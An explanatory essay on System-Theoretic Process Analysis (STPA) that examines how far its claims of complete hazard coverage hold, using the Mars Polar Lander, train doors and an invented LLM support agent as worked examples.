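# STPA's claim to systematic hazard coverage, applied to AI systems in organizations

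## How STPA finds hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which means working out how a system could cause harm before it does. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers that give commands and get information back, then takes the commands one at a time and asks when each could be dangerous. A controller can be a pilot, a plant manager, a regulator or a computer program. The method comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) laid out the theory, and Leveson and Thomas (2018) later wrote the working handbook. The examples in *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) range from hospital painkiller pumps to nuclear plants and self-driving cars.

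### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In older methods, such as fault tree analysis, engineers divide the system into components, ask how each one might fail, and trace the chain of failures that would end in an accident. This suits machines whose accidents begin with a stuck valve or a snapped cable. But a system can also do harm while every part meets its specification, and Leveson uses the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander to show how.

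Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, stopped transmitting on schedule before it entered the atmosphere, and never made contact again. Each of its three legs carried a sensor to detect touchdown, because the lander might tip over if the software didn't shut off the descent engines almost immediately. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the jolt could make a sensor falsely signal a landing, for an average of between 5 and 33 milliseconds in ground tests. The software read the sensors every ten milliseconds, treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown, and stored the result. It began to use the stored result at 40 metres. A false touchdown stored earlier would have made it shut off the engines at that height, and the lander would have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

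The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission, and its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives this as the most probable cause. The review board could not rule out other causes because the lander sent no data during its descent. Engineers had known about the false signal. According to JPL, the software was supposed to ignore it, but the written requirement did not describe it and the programmers did not allow for it. One extra line of code fixed the problem for the next lander.

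Leveson classes this as an accident without a failure. She defines a failure as a part not doing what its requirements call for. Here the legs vibrated as expected, and the software shut off the engines on the signal that its programmers had been told meant "landed". The label is somewhat debatable, since JPL's board also wrote that the logic for ignoring early signals "was not properly implemented". But nothing wore out or snapped, and sturdier legs or a more reliable computer would not have saved the spacecraft.

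Her alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), the theory of accidents on which STPA is built. According to STAMP, accidents happen when nothing keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits, called safety constraints. One constraint on the lander was that the engines must keep firing until the legs are on the ground. A constraint can be violated because a part breaks, because the requirements have a gap, or because a manager never hears that the operators ignore an instruction. This makes safety a problem of control, a term Leveson and Thomas use broadly to cover interlocks and backup parts, but also maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance and workplace culture.

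### The control loop

The basic unit of an STPA diagram is a loop. A *controller* is a person, team, program or AI agent that gives commands, called *control actions*, to reach a goal. The *controlled process* is whatever the controller acts on, and *feedback* is the information the controller receives about that process.

The controller also contains a *process model* and a *decision rule*. The process model is the controller's representation of the thing it controls and its surroundings. The decision rule, which engineers usually call the control algorithm, uses this model to select an action. In a human controller, the process model is a mental picture and the decision rule is a mixture of training, written procedure and habit.

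In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) describes the Mars lander's command to disable its thrusters as the control action. The feedback was a touchdown signal that arrived in mid-air, so the controller's process model showed the spacecraft already on the ground. The decision rule, to cut the engines after landing, was sensible, but the controller applied it using an incorrect process model.

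Real systems contain many such loops, arranged in layers. Air traffic control instructs a flight crew, the crew sets the aircraft's automation, and the automation operates the brakes. The automation is therefore the controller in its loop with the brakes and the controlled process in its loop with the crew.

### An invented support agent

A single fictional case illustrates the four steps of STPA. An internet provider answers its customers through an LLM agent, a large language model that plans and acts through software tools. The agent can message customers, issue refunds and escalate a case to a human. A human reviewer must approve any refund above $200, and an automated monitor can suspend the agent. An operations manager sets the refund policy and the targets for closing cases. An outside vendor owns the language model and occasionally replaces it with a new version.

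### Step one: losses and hazards

The analysis begins by identifying the people who have a stake in the system and the outcomes they refuse to accept, which Leveson and Thomas call *losses*. Death and injury are the usual losses, but a failed mission or a leak of private data also qualifies. For the internet provider, suppose there are three losses: customers lose money that belongs to them, the company pays out money it does not owe, and private customer information leaks.

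A *hazard* is a state of the system that, together with worst-case conditions outside it, will lead to a loss. The support system has at least these:

- H-1: The company pays a refund that the customer is not due.
- H-2: A customer who is due a refund is still without it after the promised date.
- H-3: Customer information is in the hands of someone with no right to it.

The worst-case clause separates what designers can control from what they can't. If a nuclear plant releases radioactive material, it may harm nobody if the wind blows out to sea. The release is still a hazard, because the engineers can control the release but not the wind. Similarly, a stranger who receives a customer's address may never use it, but the disclosure is still a hazard (H-3).

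Beginners often include causes in this list. "The model invents an order number" is one cause of H-1, and an analyst who lists it as the hazard will tend to overlook the others. States that the system needs for its ordinary work don't belong either. Being in flight, for example, is not a hazard even though an aircraft in flight could crash, because aircraft are built to fly. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to at most about seven to ten entries and then rewriting each as a constraint, so that H-1 becomes "the company must not pay refunds that customers are not due". A further constraint can cover what happens if the hazard arises anyway, for example that the company must detect and recover a wrong payment.

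### Step two: the control structure

Next the analyst draws the *control structure*, a model of who controls what. Height on the page stands for authority, with control actions running down and feedback running up. The support system looks like this:

| Controller | Acts on | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | Reviewer, monitor, agent | Sets policy, targets and the approval limit; restarts the agent after a suspension | Weekly figures on refunds, complaints and closing times |
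| Vendor | Agent | Replaces the model | Error reports from the company |
| Human reviewer | Agent | Approves or rejects refunds above $200 | The agent's request and its summary of the case |
| Automated monitor | Agent | Suspends the agent | A log of the agent's actions |
| Support agent | Customers' cases and accounts | Messages customers, issues refunds, escalates | Customers' messages, account records, payment confirmations |

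The agent sits near the bottom with four controllers above it, only one of which, the manager, has authority over any of the others.

"Escalates" is hard to classify. It can pass for a control action because the agent's decision changes what happens to the case, but the message goes up to the reviewer, whom the agent has no authority to command. In a similar case from aviation, Leveson and Thomas treat a pilot's declaration of an emergency as feedback. The declaration sets off a response from air traffic control but gives the pilot no authority over it. Leveson and Thomas add that mislabelling an item like this seldom matters much, because the same problem usually turns up in a later step.

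A line on the diagram means only that a channel exists. The reviewer may be slow or approve requests unread, and the agent may pay out without waiting for an answer. In later steps, analysts work out how each controller might misbehave. The lines represent functional connections, so at this stage it doesn't matter whether an approval travels by email or through a dashboard.

Analysts normally start with a coarse drawing and refine it. They assign each controller its responsibilities, ask what it must know to meet them, and check that some feedback supplies that knowledge. This can expose a flaw early. For example, the reviewer must stop large refunds that customers are not due, which requires knowing what a customer has already received. In the table, the reviewer's only source for that is a summary written by the agent under review.

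### Step three: unsafe control actions

The analyst now takes every control action in the structure and looks for the conditions that would make it dangerous. An *unsafe control action* (UCA) is one that, given or withheld in a particular context, will lead to a hazard in the worst case. Leveson and Thomas list four ways for this to happen, a set they call "provably complete", and give each a column in a table. Here is the row for the agent's refunds:

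| Control action | Not providing it causes a hazard | Providing it causes a hazard | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue refund | The agent does not issue a refund when the customer has returned a router and the company owes the deposit [H-2] | The agent issues a refund when the customer has already received one for the same router [H-1] | The agent issues a refund before the warehouse has confirmed the router's return [H-1] | The agent goes on crediting the monthly fee after a service outage has ended [H-1] |

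The last column applies only to actions that have a duration, such as a credit that repeats until somebody stops it. A one-off refund has no duration, so the analyst would mark the cell "not applicable". Mistakes in the amount go in the second column, because an agent that refunds $90 on a $19 charge has still provided the action. A cell can hold several entries or none.

Each entry for an unsafe control action names the controller, the type of unsafe action, the action itself, the context and the hazard it leads to. Specifying the context takes most of the work, because an action such as issuing a refund is safe or unsafe only in particular circumstances. The context must describe the actual situation, not what the controller believes. "The agent issues a refund when it wrongly believes that none has gone out" mixes the unsafe action with one of its causes, which STPA identifies in step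 four.

The analyst keeps an entry in the table even when a safeguard exists. The reviewer might well catch a duplicate refund of $300, but the entry stays because the reviewer might miss it and because nobody would deliberately build an agent that pays twice. The analyst then turns each entry into a rule for the controller. In this case, the agent must not issue a refund when the customer has already received one for the same router.

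### Step four: loss scenarios

The last step is to explain why an unsafe control action could occur, or why a safe one could fail to have its effect. Each such explanation is called a *loss scenario*.

In one scenario for the duplicate refund, a staff member refunds the customer by phone in the morning, using an older billing program. That afternoon, the customer asks the agent about the same router. The account record shows no refund, so the agent's process model is wrong, and it pays again even though it follows its instructions exactly. To complete the scenario, someone still has to ask why the record was wrong. Perhaps the older program updates the account record only at night.

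Leveson and Thomas insist on asking why a controller's process model is wrong. In one of their examples, an aircraft's automatic brakes fail to engage on landing because the brake controller's process model still represents the plane as airborne. They then look for reasons the touchdown signal is missing. One possible reason is that the wheels slide on a wet runway and turn too slowly to register a landing.

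Unsafe control actions can result from bad feedback. They can also result from a faulty decision rule, such as a refund policy that requires the agent to pay whenever a customer disputes a charge. A controller may also receive an unsafe command from another controller, such as a reviewer who approves a duplicate refund. Hardware may also fail.

In the remaining scenarios, the controller acts correctly but its action doesn't prevent the loss. For example, the monitor detects a run of strange refunds and suspends the agent, but forty payments are already in the bank's queue and still go out. In the tutorial that covers the lander, Thomas divides loss scenarios more formally into four classes.

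Engineers use the scenarios to decide what to fix or test. For the duplicate refund, they might require that both billing programs post to one record before the agent can pay. For the forty payments, they might give the monitor a way to freeze the queue. Such changes alter the control structure, so the analyst updates the diagram and returns to an earlier step.

By the end, the provider has a file that links each scenario to a control action, each unsafe control action to a hazard, and each hazard to a loss. Suppose the company then puts the file into a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assessor can follow the references and check every entry. But as with any hazard analysis, the assessor also has to ask how anyone knows that nothing important is missing.

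## The claim that four types of unsafe control action are complete

In *Ontological Analysis* (2005), Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, asks whether people who have analysed a system for hazards have thought of everything and, if so, how they know. He calls this the completeness question and thinks some forms of it have a provable answer. An engineer can prove that a design fulfils its written requirements, but no similar proof can establish that the requirements were the right ones.

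His group tried to shrink the unprovable part when it verified a mobile-phone protocol. It started from a description so simple that hardly anyone could dispute it, a queue that messages leave in the order they entered. The group then added detail in small steps until it reached the real protocol, and one member proved by hand, in about a hundred pages, that each step was faithful to the one before. Any remaining doubt about completeness concerned only the opening description. Such results have *relative completeness*, meaning they cover every case in a given model but nothing the model omits.

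Ladkin wrote that analysts could not answer his question with common hazard analysis methods. One of his examples was HAZOP, in which a team applies prompt words like "more", "less" and "reverse" to each parameter of a chemical plant, such as flow or pressure.

In the STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas consider whether the method needs a fifth type of unsafe control action and answer that the four are "provably complete—there is no other category of unsafe control action". The four types are the columns of the refund table: not providing the action, providing it, providing it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and providing it for the wrong duration.

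Leveson and Thomas treat mistakes of direction, like mistakes of amount, as a subcategory of providing the action. The column for that type includes three failures of an aircraft's automatic brakes. The brakes can engage during a normal take-off, when any braking is dangerous. After landing, when braking is right, they can brake too weakly, or brake unevenly and turn the aircraft to one side.

The claim is that the four categories are complete, so the table of unsafe control actions needs no fifth column. This doesn't mean that the four columns contain the right entries. Leveson and Thomas state the claim without a proof, but one follows from a formal definition that Thomas had already published.

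### Why two types are enough

In a report for Sandia National Laboratories, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) defined a hazardous control action as a tuple (S, T, CA, C). Thomas (2013) developed the definition in a doctoral thesis of the same title. S is the controller, T is the type, CA is the control action and C is the context. The type has only two values, *provided* and *not provided*.

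Thomas's running example is the automatic door of a train. Opening the door while the train is moving is written as the tuple (door controller, provided, open doors, train is moving). The last element is the context, a set of conditions that each assign one value to one variable, such as "train motion: stopped". A tuple counts as hazardous only if it can cause one of the hazards on the analyst's list.

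Two values are enough to classify the first difference between a dangerous run's commands and a safe run's. Suppose someone logs, at every instant, whether the controller is giving each of its possible commands, then compares the log of a dangerous run with that of a safe run that began in the same circumstances. If the logs are identical, the controller's commands did not make the difference. If they differ, then because every entry is yes or no, the dangerous log must first differ by having either a yes in place of a no (provided) or a no in place of a yes (not provided).

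The log already captures timing, since a late command appears as a no at the instant it was due, and a premature one appears as a yes before some condition has come about. Thomas rewrites vague entries in terms of such conditions, changing "The robotic arm captures the space vehicle too early" to "the arm captures the vehicle while its thrusters are on", which also gives engineers something they can design against.

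The analyst handles duration by splitting a lasting action into a start command and a stop command. If the brakes release too soon, the stop command was given too early, and if they stay on too long, it was not given when needed. Leveson and Thomas do this with the aircraft brakes and note that the analysis covers the same issues with or without the split. The analyst can handle amounts similarly by treating "brake gently" and "brake hard" as different commands.

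The proof is sound. It is also close to a tautology, because it uses no facts about trains or aircraft and would hold for any controller.

It does depend on reading the log instant by instant. Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, translate unsafe control actions into temporal logic so that software can check a design against them, and they point out that "not provided" has two readings. The strict one requires the controller to send the command at every step at which the context holds:

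G(cv → ca)

Here G means "always", cv means that the context holds, and ca means that the controller sends the control action. Doors that open ten seconds into a fire break this rule for those ten seconds. The looser reading only requires the controller to send the control action at least once before the context ends. Doors that open late satisfy the looser reading, so under it lateness needs a separate type.

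Thomas's tables have the same difficulty, since a context such as "train stopped, emergency" can last for minutes. Opening the doors in that context is safe unless it is done too late, so he adds columns for "too early" and "too late". He also adds them because, in his experience, analysts find more unsafe actions when timing is explicit in the table than when it is only implicit.

### The train doors, case by case

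Thomas begins with three hazards:

- The doors close on a person in the doorway.
- The doors open when the train is moving or is not in a station.
- Passengers or staff cannot get out in an emergency.

He then takes the context variables from the hazards. Three of them are whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, and whether the train is at a platform. Each has two values, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. The controller has four commands (open, stop opening, close, stop closing) and can give or withhold each one, so the analyst has 8 × 4 × 2 = 64 cases to judge. These are Thomas's verdicts for the "open" command, with similar contexts merged:

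| Train | Emergency | At a platform | Giving "open" | Withholding "open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Either | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Moving | Yes | Either | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | Hazardous only if late | Hazardous |
| Stopped | No | No | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Stopped | No | Yes | Not hazardous | Depends on the doorway |

The five rows cover all eight contexts. The bottom right cell has no single answer, because leaving the doors shut at a platform is dangerous if they have just closed on somebody but only annoying otherwise. The analyst needs a fourth variable, whether a person is in the doorway, which doubles the grid to 16 contexts and 128 cases.

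In general, take a controller with *a* commands and *n* context variables, where the variables can take k₁, k₂, …, kₙ values. The number of cases is

N = 2 × a × k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ

and the total for a control structure is the sum of N over its controllers. The timing columns add further questions for each case in which the controller gives the command.

The number of combinations grows quickly, so Thomas keeps the values coarse. Speed has infinitely many values, but for the doors it only matters whether the train is moving. "Emergency" can stand for fire, smoke or toxic gas, since all of them call for an evacuation. The values can be as coarse as the analyst likes, as long as they cover every possibility. "Open" and "closed" leave out a partly open door, which is easy to overlook.

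*Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides on the same method, includes the partly open door. It lists five variables for the door controller, four with two real-world values and one with three, which makes 48 contexts and 384 cases. The slides also allow every variable to be "unknown". Including that value would raise the total to 2,592 cases, although "unknown" describes the controller's process model and not the state of the train.

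Thomas gives an algorithm that a computer can use to list all these combinations. Engineers then strike out the harmless ones. He calls this a trimming exercise because the list is a superset of the real hazardous control actions, so nobody has to add any. But the list covers only the hazardous control actions that the analyst's variables, values and commands can express.

### From complete types to covered hazards

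Before an analyst can conclude that the finished table covers every hazard the controllers could bring about through their commands, four more things have to be true:

1. The hazard list contains every hazard that matters.
2. The control structure contains every controller and every action that each can take.
3. The context variables include every condition that makes a difference, and their values cover every possibility.
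4. The analyst judges every case correctly.

The conclusion follows from these premises. For any dangerous thing that a controller could do or fail to do, the resulting hazard is on the list, the controller and the command are in the drawing, and the circumstances match one of the rows. The case falls in one half of that row's yes-or-no split, and the analyst marks it as hazardous.

Only the split has been proved. The premises are claims about a particular railway, and someone has to check whether they are true. Thomas concedes in his thesis that the approach is "not infallible" and relies on the user to identify the relevant variables and values.

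The 2012 report defines the variables as those that the hazards refer to, so omitting a hazard can remove a variable from the analysis. Suppose an analyst forgets the hazard about getting out in an emergency. No other hazard refers to an emergency, so that variable is lost too, and the table has 64 cases instead of 128. The analyst fills in all 64, and a reviewer would find no blank cells, but the results include a rule that the doors must never open when the train has stopped away from a platform. If a fire breaks out in a tunnel, software that follows this rule will keep the passengers inside.

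The same thing could happen to the invented internet provider, whose three hazards concern refunds and private data. Suppose its support agent tells a customer to open a router's power supply while it is plugged in. The list of control actions includes messaging customers. But none of the hazards involves injury, so the grid has no variable for whether the equipment is live, and no row would identify the message as dangerous.

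If an unsafe action fits none of the hazards, Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to treat it as a sign that a hazard may be missing and to revise the list. This is only a partial remedy. The grid won't generate such an action, so somebody has to happen to think of it, for example because an engineer on the team once worked on tunnel evacuations.

Leaving out a controller or command also removes cases without any sign that they are missing. Even when nothing is left out, an analyst can misjudge a case. In the second row of the door table, a train is moving with an emergency on board, and Thomas judges it safe to withhold "open" even though the passengers can't get off. He assumes that they can escape into the next car, so his verdict could be wrong for a train without connecting doors. His thesis also has a 16-row table for closing a steam valve in a nuclear plant, and he asks experts to review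 the assumptions behind its verdicts before anyone relies on them.

Published examples can have gaps too. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2014) counts STPA among the methods that try to identify all hazards. He also recalls that Daniel Jackson analysed an example from one of Leveson's books in the modelling language Alloy and found problems that STPA had missed. A member of Ladkin's group then used another method and found things that Jackson seemed to have missed. This is weak evidence about STPA in particular because, as Ladkin says, people commonly improve on somebody else's worked example. Still, we would expect such gaps if the four types are complete but the inputs are incomplete.

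### Two types, four or six

The proof needs only two types, so the handbook's four are a convention. The list has also changed. In 2012 Thomas's version of the first type included an action that is "not followed", which the handbook covers under loss scenarios. Early applications of STPA omitted "applied too long". According to a footnote in Thomas's thesis, it was added in 2011, after his procedure for the train doors found unsafe actions that earlier analyses had missed.

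Other authors divide the same ground differently. Petzold and von Hanxleden use six types, because they separate too early from too late and stopped too soon from applied too long. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, use four, but a different four: not provided when needed, wrongly provided when not needed, incorrect magnitude, and incorrect timing. Here is where three mistakes would go under each scheme:

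| Mistake | Thomas, two types | Leveson and Thomas, four | Petzold and von Hanxleden, six | Chen and Fleming, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors open late in a fire | Not provided at the moment of need | Too early, too late or out of order | Too late | Incorrect timing |
| Brakes engage too weakly | Provided | Provided | Provided | Incorrect magnitude |
| Brakes stay on too long | "Stop" not provided | Stopped too soon or applied too long | Applied too long | Presumably incorrect timing |

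Any of these lists is adequate if every mistake fits one of its types, but small changes of wording can leave some mistakes out. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes the second type as providing a control action "when unnecessary". If an aircraft brakes too weakly after landing, but at the right time and for the right period, the mistake doesn't fit that type, because braking was necessary. It doesn't fit any of the others either. The handbook's broader wording does include it, because it covers any case where providing the action leads to a hazard.

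Analysts also differ in what they apply the types to. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) uses four types close to the handbook's (provided, not provided, duration and timing) but applies them to feedback as well as control actions. A table built this way has more rows but the same number of types.

Chen and Fleming go furthest in claiming completeness. They have language models read a technical document and list its sensors, controllers and actuators, the parts that carry out a controller's commands. A simple program then combines these with the four types, which they describe as "ensuring completeness and preventing omissions". With N_S sensors, N_C controllers and N_A actuators, their count is

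N = 4 × (N_A + N_C × N_A + N_S × N_C × N_A)

The three terms cover faults that begin at an actuator, controller or sensor and travel down a single path. For a self-driving car with three sensors, one controller and three actuators, the formula gives 4 × (3 + 3 + 9) = 60. The formula has no term for context, so these 60 differ in kind from the 64 train door cases.

On documents from a collection of 100 patents, the program raised the average number of cases from about 4, when the models wrote freely, to about 111. But it could combine only the parts that the models had found. Pooling four searches gave the highest recall, the share of real components that made the list, at 92 per cent, but it also added many false entries. After those were filtered out, recall was 81 per cent. If the models missed one actuator in the car, the formula would give 40 cases instead of 60, and the program would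 produce all 40 correctly. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well miss less, but the program still can't detect what they miss.

Chen and Fleming's scheme has a second gap, which better reading would not close. They assume that a fault keeps its type as it passes through the system, so that missing information can lead only to a missing action. The internet provider's duplicate refund is a counterexample, because a missing record led the agent to make a payment it should have withheld.

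### What the grid makes visible

Thomas defends the approach by arguing that every method requires a search for dangerous contexts, which analysts do either openly, with the variables written down, or in their heads. With a fault tree, they do much of it in their heads. His 2012 report reproduces a tree for aircraft collision avoidance that covers the cases in which no alert appears and in which the air traffic controller takes the alert for a false alarm. It omits the case in which the alert appears and the controller doesn't notice it. Nothing in the tree marks the omission, so a reviewer has to think of the missing case unprompted.

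A reviewer can find omissions more easily in a grid. If nobody has judged the case of a stopped train with an emergency on board, the cell beside that description is blank. Thomas has used short sets of rules to fill in tables with hundreds of rows, and software can then report any row that no rule covers.

Software can also look for contexts in which both giving and withholding a command are hazardous. No door controller can be safe in such a context. The moving train with a fire on board is an example, unless passengers can reach another car. If designers find the conflict early, they know to change something other than the controller, perhaps by adding connecting doors or making the brakes stop the train sooner. Brainstorming might find the same conflict, but it wouldn't show that the team had checked the other contexts.

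Thomas and Leveson (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, argue that the search for causes should be as rigorous as the fixed four-part form of an unsafe control action. They want analysts to begin with a few broad classes because these are easy to review for coverage.

This is a good argument for the grid, though it applies far better to blank cells than to missing columns. A table without the "emergency" variable looks finished. Even so, the grid gives the team a written list of variables, which brainstorming alone does not. The list is short enough to read aloud to a train driver, who may reveal the gap by asking what happens in a fire.

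*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) sets rules for how language models performing STPA should report the limits of their results. The model must state how many unsafe control actions it found across how many control actions, list its assumptions and the areas it did not cover, and warn that further hazards may exist. It must never imply that the analysis is complete. Human analysts could follow the same rules. For the train doors, the report might read "128 cases judged, for four commands and four variables, drawn from three hazards", and an assessor could begin by asking whether there is a fourth hazard.

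## How far the causes of unsafe control can be covered

The completeness claim covers the unsafe control actions listed in step three of STPA, but not their causes, which are identified in step four. A duplicate refund belongs to the second of the four types of unsafe control action whatever its cause, which could be a slow billing program, a badly worded policy or a thief. Leveson and Thomas do not claim that anyone can list all the causes.

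Researchers also formalised the two steps at different times. Thomas had published his procedure for the train doors by 2013, but *Developing systematic procedures to identify causal factors in systems theoretic process analysis* (2014) still described the search for causes as having "received less attention".

### Walking round the control loop

In the older way of building loss scenarios, the analyst starts from an unsafe control action and works backward round the control loop. The analyst uses a diagram of the loop with well over a dozen labels for things that can go wrong, such as "measurement inaccuracies" near the sensor and "conflicting control actions" near the controlled process. At each label, the analyst asks whether that flaw could explain the unsafe action. The analyst then goes round the loop again to consider safe actions that fail to take effect.

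This gives the analyst many ideas but no easy way to tell when the search is finished. Leveson and Thomas list five possible reasons why the aircraft's brake controller gets no touchdown signal, including a crosswind landing that produces conflicting readings, and end the list with "Etc." Unlike a table of unsafe control actions, the list has no blank cells to show that a reason is missing.

The labels also overlap. While an aircraft's anti-skid system is working, the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero, and the brake controller may treat the aircraft as stopped. Leveson and Thomas classify this as correct feedback that the controller misinterprets. A page later, they give zero wheel speed on a moving aircraft as an example of inadequate feedback. Both descriptions are reasonable, but two analysts could put the same scenario under different labels, which makes gaps harder for a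 reviewer to spot.

Analysts must also judge how far to take an explanation. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German paper on road-vehicle safety, notes that the STPA literature allows different levels of detail in loss scenarios. Leveson and Thomas warn, though, that the most common mistake is to list single factors such as "loss of power", which makes it easy to overlook how several factors combine.

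### Thomas's four classes

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, quotes a complaint about the older method: "The UCA process works well, but the scenario process feels ad-hoc." He instead gives every scenario a fixed form, as step three does for unsafe control actions (UCAs). Each scenario begins as a pair of statements that locate the problem in one part of the control loop.

The table applies the four classes to the duplicate refund, with the payment system as the controlled process:

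| Class | Starting point | What happens | Duplicate refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Controller | An input correctly indicates the context | The controller gives the unsafe command | The account record shows this morning's refund. The customer insists that it was for a different router, and the agent pays again |
| 2. Feedback | The context is real | The controller's feedback or other input does not adequately indicate it | The older billing program has not yet updated the record, so the agent sees no earlier refund and pays again |
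| 3. Control path | The controller does not give the command | The process receives it anyway | The agent refuses a second refund, but the connection to the payment system timed out earlier and now resends the first command |
| 4. Process | The process does not receive the command | The process acts as if it had | The payment system crashes halfway through a batch of refunds, restarts and pays the whole batch again |

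In an earlier version of the slides, Thomas called these classes "inadequate" controller behaviour, feedback, control execution and process behaviour. He later changed "inadequate" to "unsafe" but hardly changed the paired statements. In class 4, he replaced some uses of "applies" with "effectively performs", which is clearer because a process can't apply a command it never received.

If the unsafe action is a failure to act, classes 3 and 4 are reversed, so the controller gives the right command but it has no effect. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), a workshop by MIT and Google, uses the example of an engineer who does not withdraw a new software version that is harming customers. The engineer may see the errors but distrust the tool for restoring the old version (class 1). The monitoring may rely on artificial requests that never reach the broken part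 of the service (class 2). In class 3, the engineer orders the old version restored, but a freeze on all changes blocks the order. In class 4, the order arrives, but the service rejects it because a colleague's emergency repair has left the system in a state that doesn't match its records.

Sorting scenarios this way helps engineers see which ones a fix would miss. Suppose the internet provider gives every refund a unique number and the payment system rejects any number it has already paid. That would stop the repeated command in class 3, but not the refunds in classes 1 and 2, where the agent issues a new refund with a new number. A company that tests only how its agent responds to accurate records has tested only class 1.

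Thomas has analysts look for fixes at this broad level before going into detail. They then refine each scenario by asking what could cause it, with and without a failed part. The quick way is to ask specialists, who in one real project produced a set of answers in under 15 minutes. For more rigour, the analyst can use a generic model of the relevant part of the loop. The model of a controller has six elements: its responsibilities, its decision rule, its process model, how it interprets inputs, its current mode, and any other inputs it receives. For class 1, Thomas stops the analysis at the controller's boundary. If another input misled the controller, the source of that input belongs in class 2.

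### What a proof of coverage could establish

Thomas says one advantage of the formal structure is that it "can enable mathematical proofs for properties like scenario coverage". He gives no proof, but there is a short one for the classes themselves.

Suppose the payment system has refunded a customer twice for the same router. If the agent ordered the second refund, its inputs either adequately indicated the first one (class 1) or didn't (class 2). If the agent didn't order it, the payment system either received an order that came from somewhere else or arose along the way (class 3), or paid without an order (class 4). Each split is a yes-or-no question, so the four classes cover every possibility. The same argument works for a required action that didn't happen, except that class 3 then means the process didn't receive the command, and class 4 means it received the command but didn't carry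 it out.

The classes can overlap without harming the proof. Thomas requires only one input to be correct in class 1, so a controller with one good sensor and one bad one can fall into both class 1 and class 2. The Mars Polar Lander failure arguably falls into both too. The false signal from the unfolding legs is class 2. But that signal had probably ended well before the software cut the engines on the stored result, and cutting them while the sensors correctly showed no landing is class 1. Thomas uses class 2 to derive a requirement to filter out brief signals, and class 1 to derive a ban on cutting the engines without an active landing signal.

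Small changes in wording can leave gaps here, as they can with the four types of unsafe control action. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) turns the classes into four guiding questions for analyzing an AI company's coding agent. The third and fourth questions both assume that the controller receives correct feedback and issues the correct action. Suppose the support agent's record is wrong, but the agent refuses the second refund for an unrelated reason, and the connection then resends the first command. Neither question strictly covers this case, because the feedback was incorrect. Thomas's class 3 does, because it doesn't require correct feedback. An analyst would probably notice this scenario anyway, but a proof can't depend on the analyst doing so.

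The proof also starts from an unsafe control action that somebody has already identified. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system whose 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, or 16 scenarios for each control action. If the analyst leaves one control action out of the control structure, the analysis misses its 16 scenarios, and step four offers no systematic way to find them.

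Even if the list from step three is perfect, the proof establishes only which classes the causes fall into, not the specific causes within each class. Thomas names eleven common causes of bad feedback, including delays, corruption and information in a form that the controller can't use, and then writes "Etc." He labels his examples from real projects "not a checklist". The generic controller model narrows the search, but it is complete only in the relative sense discussed earlier. Thomas also ends its list of six elements with "Etc.", and those six cover every cause only if the controller has no other relevant parts.

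Thomas's lander example shows where logic is no longer enough to find the causes. Suppose the touchdown sensor works as specified but reports a landing in mid-air. According to its specification, it reports a landing when vibration exceeds a certain level, so the analyst can deduce from the specification alone that the vibration exceeded that level in mid-air. Someone who knows the spacecraft then has to work out what could shake the legs that hard during the descent. Thomas suggests the unfolding of the legs and the opening of the parachute, and again leaves the list open with "Etc."

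Considering only known causes would let a team finish its list but would defeat the purpose of the analysis. According to the German paper on road vehicles, an analysis confined to known weaknesses could find far fewer of the conditions that trigger hazards. Language models can add causes to the list. Carlucci and colleagues had one instance of a model propose loss scenarios for each unsafe control action and another group them, and they advise readers to treat the results as "a set of candidates rather than a complete list".

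*Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) points out that STPA has no automated protection against inconsistencies and invalid assumptions, and proposes using formal models to check whether safety constraints and assumptions agree. These checks could expose a scenario that rests on a false assumption, but they would not find a physical cause that nobody had put into the model.

### Eight years of trials

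Thomas wrote in 2024 that the new approach had been "tested for 8 years". He lists 14 applications, from a nuclear study in 2016 to work with Qualcomm and Google in 2024, and reports that the approach found previously overlooked loss scenarios and causes in every case. He also reports that results became more repeatable and depended less on who did the analysis. The drawbacks are additional rules and more time to teach and learn them. He found it unclear whether the analysis itself takes longer, and in some cases it took less time.

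These are case reports, mostly from the people who developed the method or their students and collaborators. Thomas is an author of four of the 14. Six more are MIT theses, including Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, which Leveson supervised. Another comes from MIT and its Lincoln Laboratory, and Thomas describes the Google work as a collaboration. Only the US Army and Qualcomm entries list no one from MIT. These affiliations do not make the findings false.

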